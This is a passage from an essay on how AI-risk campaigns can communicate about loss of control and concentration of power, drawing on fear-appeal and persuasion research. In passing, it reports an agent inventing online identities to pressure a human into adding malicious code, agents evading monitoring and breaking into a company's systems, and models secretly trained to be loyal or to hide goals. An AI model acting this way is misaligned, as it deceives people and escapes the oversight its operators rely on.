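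An actual incident with an AI agent seems the most promising way to introduce loss of control, because it illustrates the abstract risk and leads naturally to the reporting rule. The campaign still has to explain why people might be unable to contain a similar incident in the future. An advert could say, "This time, engineers noticed and stopped it. We want a law that makes companies tell someone when it happens." For viewers who want to know how bad it could get, the campaign can state its views on extinction plainly on its website.

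Some campaigns try to avoid the choice by combining several concerns. *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), a petition launched in August, asks people to support keeping humans in charge, preventing concentration of power, protecting human experience and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. People can sign for different reasons, which helps build a coalition. But a legislator can't tell which law the signatories want or which item they would fight for, so the campaign still needs a specific bill.

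The table suggests which harm to mention first to different audiences. Most of the recommendations are inferences from incomplete evidence, so a campaign should test them before spending much money.

| Audience | Goal | Harm to speak of first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with little interest in AI | Make AI a higher priority | Jobs or children | Moderate for appeal: both did well in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, which had no control group |
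| Adults with little interest in AI | Get calls for the 72-hour rule | An incident in which an agent evaded control | Weak: the remedy fits, but the message is untested |
| Parents and grandparents | Win testing and reporting duties for chatbots | Children | Moderate for appeal: all three messages scored well, especially among people over 65 |
| Workers and unions | Win protection for jobs | Jobs | Mixed: Battiston and colleagues found more demand for intervention but no more willingness to sign |
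| Conservative voters concerned about security | Win support for human control of AI | Weapons | Weak: high agreement in an advocacy group's poll and a modest score in the ranking |
| People who choose to attend a talk | Recruit volunteers | Catastrophe, with time for objections | Weak: Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 self-selected people without a control group |
| Legislators and their staff | Win limits on frontier AI | Loss of control, including the possibility of extinction | Weak to moderate: ControlAI's own counts show support but no resulting law |

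## Using emotion and stories without misleading people

Once the campaign for the 72-hour rule has chosen a harm, it has to decide how emotional to make its advert. A narrator could calmly state that an AI agent evaded its monitoring, or the advert could show an engineer discovering at three in the morning that the agent she shut down is still running.

Strong feelings make people attend to how bad an outcome is and neglect how likely it is. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When the risk was a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so the probability made much less difference.

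A frightening advert about loss of control could get much the same reaction whether the true chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in two. That is a reason to be cautious about using fear, but a flat tone can mislead people too. Someone who hears "a 5% chance of human extinction" as routine information probably hasn't understood it.

### From a threat to an action

A fear appeal describes a threat to change attitudes or behaviour. The communication researcher Kim Witte set out an influential account of how fear appeals work in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). Her account can be applied to someone watching the campaign's advert.

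The viewer first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (perceived severity) and how likely it is to reach her (perceived susceptibility). If either seems low, she loses interest. She may agree that a runaway agent is a serious problem for a software company but see no way it could affect her in Ohio.

If the threat seems serious and close, a viewer becomes afraid and looks for something to do about it. If she believes that a reporting rule would reduce the danger and that she could help bring one about, she has a sense of efficacy and may call her representative. If she doesn't, she still has to deal with her fear, so she changes the channel, makes a joke about *The Terminator* or decides that the experts are exaggerating. In Witte's model, making the threat more frightening without offering a remedy makes this avoidance more likely.

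*Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled experimental results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that also told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that didn't (d = 0.43 compared with 0.21). Fear appeals worked better when they stressed how severe the threat was and how susceptible people were to it, and when they asked for a one-time action rather than a repeated one. The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

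Other researchers read the evidence less favourably. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found only a handful of experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. An average across attitudes and intentions can hide this, because it's much easier to get people to say that smoking is dangerous than to get them to quit.

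Most fear appeals in this literature concern health, where a frightened person can protect herself by getting vaccinated. But nobody can protect herself from loss of control over AI, and calling a representative helps only if many others call too. So efficacy is the weak point of most AI messages. The 72-hour rule does have one advantage, since a call before a vote is a one-time action.

Climate researchers have warned against using fear for similar reasons. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) report that images of disaster made climate change seem important to small groups of people in Britain but also left them feeling unable to do anything about it. Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global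 warming after the catastrophic ending.

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information meant to produce negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. But none of the interventions increased the amount of tedious work people would do to have trees planted, and several reduced it. A frightening campaign is therefore likely to produce more reposts than phone calls, and the reposts aren't evidence that calls will follow.

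### Anger, worry and hope

Fear and anger change people's judgement of risk in opposite directions. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 973 Americans to material about terrorism that made them either afraid or angry. Frightened participants gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions, while angry participants were more optimistic.

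Anger seems to be a good motive for political action. Stanley and colleagues (2021) found in Australian survey data that people who were angry about climate change were more likely to take part in collective action, while anxiety about it didn't have the same link. This is a correlation, and activism may also make people angry. Anger also needs somebody to blame, so it suits concentration of power, or a company that hides an incident, better than a technical failure that nobody intended. A campaign that relies on anger may recruit volunteers who want to punish a company and don't much care whether an AI agent can escape.

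Smith and Leiserowitz (2014) found in a national US survey that worry, interest and hope were the feelings most strongly associated with support for climate policy. Worry is milder than fear, and people can stay worried about something and keep thinking about it for months, whereas they try to end fear quickly. Worry is therefore probably more useful than fear for a campaign with a vote six months away.

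Hope can make people more or less willing to act, depending on what they are hopeful about. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that good news about progress in cutting carbon emissions made people less motivated to act, because it made the danger seem smaller. Telling viewers that "engineers are making great progress on AI safety" would probably have the same effect. It is safer to make them hopeful about the remedy. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that a government could stop a race to superintelligence because the work needs a few thousand experts and machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Readers may doubt that governments would cooperate, but they can see that the problem isn't hopeless in principle. The essay then offers seven projects and asks readers to pick one and start that week.

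### One person's story

Charities often show one hungry child instead of a statistic about millions, because donors are thought to give more to a person they can identify. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants $5 and the chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave only $1.43.

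Later research casts doubt on that last result, which suggests that adding context weakens a story. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 estimates of the identifiable victim effect and found an average correlation of 0.05, or roughly d = 0.10. Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people online and found no effect. With that sample, they should have detected anything close to the original result, but they couldn't rule out an effect as weak as Lee and Feeley's average, which takes about 1,570 people per group to detect reliably. A campaign therefore has little reason to leave out statistics for fear of weakening the story.

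A story can also persuade by drawing people into a sequence of events, so that they argue with it less. In a meta-analysis, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found that reading or watching a persuasive narrative had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, a little larger than the average effect of a fear appeal.

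The comparison groups in those studies saw no story, so the results don't show that stories are better than facts. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared the two directly and found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while stories changed intentions more. Freling and colleagues (2020) also found statistics more persuasive in general, but anecdotes worked better when the threat was severe or personal. Loss of control is severe without being personal, so it's hard to say which should work better, and using both seems sensible.

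Real stories about abstract AI risks are scarce. A death linked to a chatbot has a victim and a grieving family, but it isn't a case of loss of control. *The AI Doomsday Lie* (Di Nuovo and Vinanzi, 2026) describes a closer example from August 2026. During a cybersecurity challenge, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a human into adding malicious code to software. Nobody had told it to do this. The attempt failed, and there was no evidence of harm outside the test.

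That story gives an audience a person to imagine, someone who reads messages from strangers and slowly begins to wonder who they are. An honest version would also include the less dramatic details that the testers had switched off the safety filters and given the agents open access to the internet. Di Nuovo and Vinanzi themselves warn that it is tempting to draw a straight line from such incidents to doomsday.

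A campaign can also invent a story, as long as it tells the audience so. The factual details in an invented story about an AI agent still have to be right, because viewers may remember them and forget that they came from fiction. Appel and Richter (2007) had students read a fictional story that contained false claims about the real world, and the students believed those claims more firmly two weeks later than just after reading.

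### Do reminders of death backfire?

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because they remind people of death. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. If they are right, better wording will not help much.

Their argument rests on terror management theory, which Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people cope with knowing that they will die by holding on to a culture and values that will outlast them, so a reminder of death should make them defend those values harder. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. After a distraction, everyone rates an essay that praises their country and another that criticises it. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will prefer the praising essay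 more strongly than the others do.

Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) pooled 277 such experiments and found a correlation of 0.35, which is large for psychology. Large replications haven't supported it. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic studies at about twenty laboratories, some of which followed advice from the original researchers, and found essentially no effect. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that an effect appeared when the analysis included only laboratories that had recruited enough people. Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include and still found evidence against the effect. The original literature probably exaggerates the effect a great deal, since experiments that found nothing were less likely to be published.

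Even a solid effect would not show that people reject warnings about extinction, because rating an essay about America more harshly is different from disbelieving a claim about AI. Later terror management researchers have also argued that people who are consciously thinking about death may deny the danger but may also try to reduce it, for example by using more sunscreen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 advertising study in which reminders of death made people resist change, but that study didn't concern AI.

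More direct evidence suggests otherwise. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about it, and fear appeals, many of them about fatal diseases, often work. Extinction messages may well do badly, as they did in the MaxDiff ranking, but the more likely reason seems to be that viewers can't see how AI would kill them or what they could do about it, and a campaign can explain both.

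### What *The Day After* did

Campaigners who argue that fear can change policy most often cite the television film *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast to about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983. Its first hour follows ordinary people around Lawrence, Kansas, including a doctor, a farming family and a student, while news of a crisis over Germany plays in the background. Then American missiles launch from silos among the fields and Soviet missiles strike. The rest shows survivors losing their hair to radiation sickness, queuing for water and shooting each other over food. The film ends with an on-screen statement that a real nuclear war would probably be worse.

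Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found that the film changed public opinion less than many people had expected, and less than supporters of President Reagan's defence policy had feared. Feldman and Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, found clearer effects on what viewers knew and how much they worried about nuclear war than on which policies they supported. Adams and colleagues (1986) compared national telephone polls from before and immediately after the film and also found little change in policy views.

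One likely reason is that most viewers already feared nuclear war, and many had voted in 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The film also didn't recommend a policy, so supporters of disarmament could conclude that the weapons had to go, and supporters of Reagan could conclude that America needed to be strong enough to deter an attack. Researchers also have trouble using before-and-after surveys to separate the film's effect from that of the weeks of publicity before it, which reached people who never watched.

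The best-documented effect of *The Day After* was on Ronald Reagan, who watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Campaigners like to quote that line, but they often omit the conclusion he drew next, that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He already believed this before he saw the film.

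Reagan softened his tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The film *The Day After* may have contributed, but no record shows how much of the change was due to the film rather than to other influences. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. In autumn 1983 he received a briefing on America's real war plans, which he compared with the film in his memoirs. His officials also learned that a NATO exercise that November might have alarmed Moscow. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has called it a myth that the White House sent him a telegram crediting him with a part in the treaty, though the story remains popular.

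Viewers of *The Day After* already knew what a missile was and what would happen when it landed, so Nicholas Meyer could spend the second half of the film on the consequences. People making an advert about superintelligence can't assume that viewers know what it is or what it could do.

### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026, MIRI launched the "Do Not Accept" campaign, with a film that it planned to show in cinemas and outdoor adverts in New York. The campaign treats the race to superintelligence as a contract whose terms the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) criticises the film for asserting that superintelligence "threatens everything we love" without explaining why.

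According to rcc, an emotional appeal normally shows viewers something bad, makes them feel bad about it and then asks them to help stop it. MIRI's film shows human extinction but asks viewers to help stop superintelligence, without connecting the two. The emotion therefore only persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another of rcc's complaints is that the film never defines superintelligence, which many viewers may confuse with President Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence".

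Two replies defend the film. Caleb Biddulph argues that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later, and that *The Terminator* has already made them familiar with the idea of AI killing people. Seth Herd thinks almost any advertising is better than none, because having no adverts suggests that few people really care. rcc replies to Biddulph that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, so the link to *The Terminator* seems far-fetched to them.

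Biddulph may be right that emotion should come first, but the film could still supply the link in one sentence, such as "They are trying to build machines smarter than any of us, and they don't know how to keep them under control." MIRI could show the film with that sentence to half of a test audience and without it to the other half. If rcc is right, the first group should be better able to explain the danger and more willing to sign.

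By late November the campaign's website, *Do not accept*, offered a good deal of evidence. It presents the contract's terms one by one, each followed by "You don't have to accept this". The first term is that AIs are "already escaping our control", and beneath it the site cites the July attack on the company Hugging Face, in which around 700 OpenAI agents took part. Another is that companies break their safety promises. The example is Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause development that it couldn't make safe and dropped that promise in 2026. This appeals to anger, and the site supports it with the promise's original wording and a news report.

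The term about extinction is weaker. It reads "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", but the first evidence beneath it is the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could sign that statement, and the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave about that figure. MIRI's leaders do believe that extinction is very likely, but a visitor could easily conclude that hundreds of leading researchers believe it too.

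The site asks visitors to add their names, which is feasible but doesn't obviously reduce the danger. On a separate page, MIRI asks people to contact their representatives in support of an international pause, and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge. The pledge is a clever way to address people's doubt that taking part will make a difference, because nobody has to fear turning up to a tiny march. But if the number stays low, those who pledged never get to march.

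### A tough question for Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* counted 164.8 million views that week. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman writes that Coxon had left OpenAI. Coxon had worked there earlier, but in his resignation post, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says that he resigned from Anthropic.

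Natalie Kitroeff of the *New York Times* podcast *The Daily* asked Coxon how AI could wipe out humanity. According to Zuckerman, Coxon began, "Yeah, the concrete scenario is actually a tough question." He then suggested that a future version of Claude could hack into a military drone and have it fly around killing people.

Zuckerman finds this convoluted, because somebody would first have to make armed drones reachable from the public internet. A bigger problem is that even a thousand drones wouldn't kill everyone. Coxon had warned of extinction and then described something closer to a terrorist attack. Many listeners probably also had trouble picturing how AI could cause extinction. The Tom's Guide article says that many people can't imagine a "chatbot killing us", and that its author's mother had texted her to ask why the researcher would say such a thing.

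Coxon's hesitation was honest, though. A person can be confident of losing to a chess champion without being able to say which moves will beat him, and a system much more capable than people might likewise do something nobody has thought of. Inventing a detailed scenario to satisfy an interviewer is also risky. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a chance of only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, but it may still sound convincing to a listener.

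A speaker can avoid this problem by explaining the mechanism in general terms and then giving one scenario as an example. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, had three evenings of lectures that November in which to do this. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the advantages that AI systems might have over people, including hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons, and explains why shutting the systems down may be harder than it sounds. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but he says it lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely.

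An interviewee with perhaps thirty seconds to answer could say: "Nobody knows exactly how it would happen. Companies are giving these systems control of more and more computers, money and machines. If the systems became better than us at planning and hacking, and pursued goals we didn't share, we might not be able to take that control back. It could end with an engineered virus, for example." This gives the audience a mechanism and an example without presenting either as a forecast.

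Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. But he also told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Such films give people something to imagine, but as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, they also make an AI takeover seem to belong to the world of superhero villains.

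He also had trouble with efficacy, because tens of millions of people heard that they might die by 2030 and most got no suggestion of what they could do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, faults him for not telling people what to do. He had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but that is a job for governments and companies.

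Coxon's story also shows how easily a probability can be misreported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at ">10%". Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* correctly reported this as over 10%, but Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reported it as under 10%. Writing "more than one in ten" instead of using a symbol makes this mistake less likely.

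### When an emotional message is honest

An advert in which AI cures a dying child is just as emotional as one in which AI kills her, and neither shows how likely its ending is. Some critics nonetheless think that any frightening message about superintelligence is manipulative. The essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, in *Persuasion* magazine, calls the extinction scenario a "terrifying fantasy" that could drown out sober discussion. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the argument becomes.

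In *Communications in hard mode*, a LessWrong discussion about working at MIRI, one contributor argues that emotion gets in the way when people are trying to find out what is true, but that getting the world to respond takes "human warmth and connection". That seems right, provided that finding out what is true comes first. Emotional persuasion is honest when the feeling fits what the speaker has good reason to believe, and when the audience would still feel much the same after learning what the speaker knows. By this test, it is honest to make people afraid of a real danger, but not by letting them think the Hugging Face agents wanted to kill people.

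Before releasing an emotional advert, a campaign can check four things:

1. The example is true, and the advert doesn't hide conditions that would change its meaning, such as safety filters that the testers had switched off. If the example is invented, the advert says so.
2. The advert states how uncertain the danger is in words that survive repetition. If experts disagree widely, it doesn't present the most alarming estimate as the consensus.
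3. A viewer who has never heard of the subject could explain afterwards how the thing in the advert leads to the harm. The campaign can test this by asking ten strangers.
4. The advert asks for something that the viewer can do this week, and explains how it would reduce the danger.

A script for the 72-hour rule that meets these conditions could read: "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. People contained them. But companies are racing to build far more capable AI, and they don't yet know how to make sure we could stop it. A safety researcher at one company thinks there's more than a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Other experts think that's far too high. Companies should at least have to tell someone when an AI gets around its controls. Call your representative before Thursday's vote."

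An advertising agency will want to cut the sentence about other experts first. That sentence may make the script less frightening, though nobody knows by how much, and the campaign could find out by testing the script with and without it. If the difference is small, keeping the sentence is an easy decision, and it also leaves opponents with less to expose.

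## Explaining how AI could concentrate power

Concentration of power has no obvious scene to show in an advert, because people can lose influence without anything seeming to happen. An advert about loss of control, by contrast, can show an engineer failing to shut down an agent. To explain the risk clearly, communicators need to specify who gains the ability to do what, and who can no longer stop them. AI could concentrate power in several ways. Some of the steps have already happened, while others would need AI far more capable than today's.

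### Owning what every rival needs

Building a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of data and billions of dollars. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already had much of this from their earlier businesses, so a new developer usually has to rent computing power from a large company, take its investment, or both. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The large companies therefore profit when their apparent challengers succeed. They can also add AI to software that customers already use, as Google did with its office software before raising the price.

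Money from AI can buy political influence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms to elect candidates friendly to AI, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026).

All of these steps have been visible for some time. AI Now adds that employers, banks and government agencies gain power over the people their AI systems judge, because those people often can't see how the system works or contest its decision. The claim that a handful of companies will escape every check on them is still a forecast.

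AI Now thinks the industry's power is "vastly inflated". In 2025 it called AI a bubble and noted that OpenAI had lost $5 billion. A year later the bubble hadn't burst, and Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure, though heavy spending doesn't prove that the business is sound. AI Now thinks the largest companies would benefit from the new data centres even if the AI boom failed, so a crash might leave them with fewer rivals.

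Sceptics can also point to competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that nearly matched the best American ones. US courts have also found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, so antitrust law, an older check on corporate power, still works, though slowly.

### Machines that replace people who could refuse

A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs help. Soldiers have to surround the legislature, officials have to carry out his orders, and most other people have to keep going to work. Any of them can refuse. If machines did these jobs and obeyed only the president, people could no longer stop him by refusing.

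Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state could gain a private army without anyone setting out to build one. During a crisis, a military might rush to replace soldiers with robots because a rival country is doing so. The head of state is often the formal commander, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. He wouldn't need the whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

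Armed forces already use AI. Birnbaum mentions reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. These uses fall far short of replacing soldiers, and Forethought says that every route to a coup it describes depends on AI much more advanced than today's.

A sceptic can reply that officers have little reason to buy machines that make them dispensable, and that a robot could be better than a frightened conscript at refusing an unlawful order. Forethought agrees that safeguards could make the risk very low, but doubts that it would be easy to specify how the machines should behave in a constitutional crisis where courts, generals and the president disagree about what is legal.

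### Hidden loyalties and private access

Power could also become concentrated inside an AI company. Suppose AI systems come to do most of a company's research and answer to its chief executive. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model behaves well in tests and helps build a successor with the same hidden loyalty. Some years later, the defence ministry buys a system descended from these models.

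Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought describes such deception as basic and easy to discover for now. An executive would struggle to arrange it today without his engineers noticing.

An executive or official might not need AI that is secretly loyal to him if he had the best models to himself. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required them to disclose publicly what those models could do. As models get better at hacking or designing weapons, companies will have good safety reasons to restrict access, but each restriction also leaves fewer people with the strongest systems. Those few could eventually outplan and outfight everyone else, though this is a forecast.

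The risk depends heavily on whether one developer gets far ahead. If several developers stay close to each other, they can test each other's systems and expose a plot to seize power. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but it expects rising costs, faster AI-driven research and perhaps government centralisation to reduce the number of competitors.

Forethought also tells a story about a fictional Dr Reeves, who runs a US government project in 2030 and ends up ordering combat robots to surround the White House. The plot depends on him replacing his researchers, making every new system secretly loyal to him, passing the military's security tests and commanding the robots before anyone stops him. A campaign would probably want to film such a memorable story, but it would need to present the story as an illustration, or viewers may take it for a prediction.

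### Losing influence without a coup

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the economy's output goes to workers as pay. Most people have money because somebody needs their labour, and companies sell coffee because those people can pay for it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI did most of that work more cheaply.

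Wages would shrink, and companies would increasingly serve whoever controlled the AI. Governments would raise less tax from workers and more from AI profits, so they would have less reason to educate people or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. A state payment to everyone would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones.

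AI could concentrate power without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. In some versions of this scenario, no person ends up holding the power, because AI systems make the decisions that matter. That outcome is closer to loss of control, so speakers should say whether they are worried about a few people having too much power or about people no longer controlling their society.

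The central step in this argument, AI replacing most human labour, hasn't happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for over a century. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil states. It has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

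In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies or changed their direction. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They think companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder.

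Jedlička is probably right that the decline would be less smooth than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll. But people can organise more easily against a nearby data centre than against a slow loss of influence, and opposition can fail.

### Why a lost job is easier to explain

In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried about his job, describes "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down the interstate. He can picture this risk because he knows the road, the trucks and the job he would lose. He has nothing similar to picture if AI gradually frees his representative from needing his taxes or his vote.

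Part of this difficulty comes from the risk itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event, and gradual concentration of power has the same problem. Journalists can report a layoff on the day it happens, but they have no such date for a parliament's gradual loss of influence.

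The benefits may also come first. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run government brings less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise for a while before they collapse. A speaker who denies these benefits will sound wrong to someone whose tax refund arrived in a day. It is better to admit that the service works and ask who could stop an official from using the same system against that person.

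People also disagree about the remedy. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. A voter who fears concentrated power may distrust every institution that could limit it, whereas a laid-off driver can ask for retraining or compensation.

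### When safety rules protect the largest companies

More competition, more public oversight and limits on how governments and companies use AI could each reduce concentration of power, but they can work against each other. Breaking up the leading developers would leave more companies competing, and some might take greater risks with safety. Stronger public oversight gives power to a government, which could abuse it.

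Licensing is the clearest example of the conflict. If developers need a licence to train the most capable models, a regulator can refuse one to a careless company. But suppose compliance costs $10 million a year for lawyers, audits and security. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half for one that earns $20 million. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics accused him of wanting to shut out competitors, though he also said the rules shouldn't burden small start-ups.

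A threshold can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 would have done for models that cost less than $100 million to train. But a newcomer loses the exemption once it is large enough to compete with the leaders, which is when compliance costs could harm competition most. Regulators could charge fees in proportion to revenue or pay for some audits themselves. They could also avoid letting the largest companies write the requirements. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) similarly argues that policymakers should rely less on industry professionals.

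People who fear losing control of AI might accept a single, tightly guarded project, but those who fear concentration of power see that as the worst arrangement. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", which leaves open when it is necessary. Some of its other proposals avoid this conflict by limiting how AI is used. They say that military AI should come from several suppliers, government AI shouldn't serve a political party, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. A campaign can ask for these limits without first deciding how many AI companies there should be.

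### Voters already distrust the companies

Americans in both parties are suspicious of AI companies' political influence. In a December 2025 poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that "large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy". Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* also reports that 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

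People respond similarly to AI money in elections. A survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about 85% were concerned about AI companies and tech executives "spending money to influence" the 2026 midterms. About three-quarters, including roughly three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI-backed super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, co-sponsored the survey.

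The campaign group Working Families Power surveyed 2,511 working-class registered voters. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports that 73% agreed that AI should benefit working people and "not just make billionaires richer" while others fear for their jobs. The statement mixes wealth, fairness and jobs, and few people would defend the alternative it offers, so the result is weak evidence on whether these voters fear control by a few people.

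Pollsters that aren't campaigning also find distrust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, in which only 5% thought the organisations leading AI development represented their interests, and 47% thought they did not. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* describes a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34. The share who distrusted technology leaders to act responsibly on AI ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp.

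People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily want the government to control AI. In July 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Yet the industry was narrowly the most popular choice to oversee AI in the Fox News poll, and it was especially popular among younger voters. The survey of young adults included an independent expert body as an option, which 36% chose, while 40% chose the federal government. The samples differ, but the answer options probably explain part of the contrast. People can also be suspicious of AI companies and still like their products. In the May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought the companies wanted more power, but smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and simplify everyday tasks.

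No published randomized experiment seems to have tested a message about concentrated AI power against a control group. The closest evidence is the 2025 ranking, in which people tended to pick messages about inequality as the least compelling, but objecting to unequal incomes is different from objecting to unchecked power.

Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests that some hostility to AI is really hostility to a few very rich people making decisions for everyone. *AI's PR is in the toilet*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, attributes the left's distrust to corporate power and the right's to social media censorship and companies' political activism. If both articles are right, a message that attacks billionaires could work well with Democrats and poorly with Republicans who admire some of them.

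A campaign could test this by randomly showing each person an unrelated video, a message about AI billionaires, or a message about an official who can no longer refuse an unlawful order, then asking whether they support a particular limit on government AI. Each of the three groups would need about 1,570 Democrats and 1,570 Republicans to detect a five-point difference within each party.

### What Ida Tarbell did to Standard Oil

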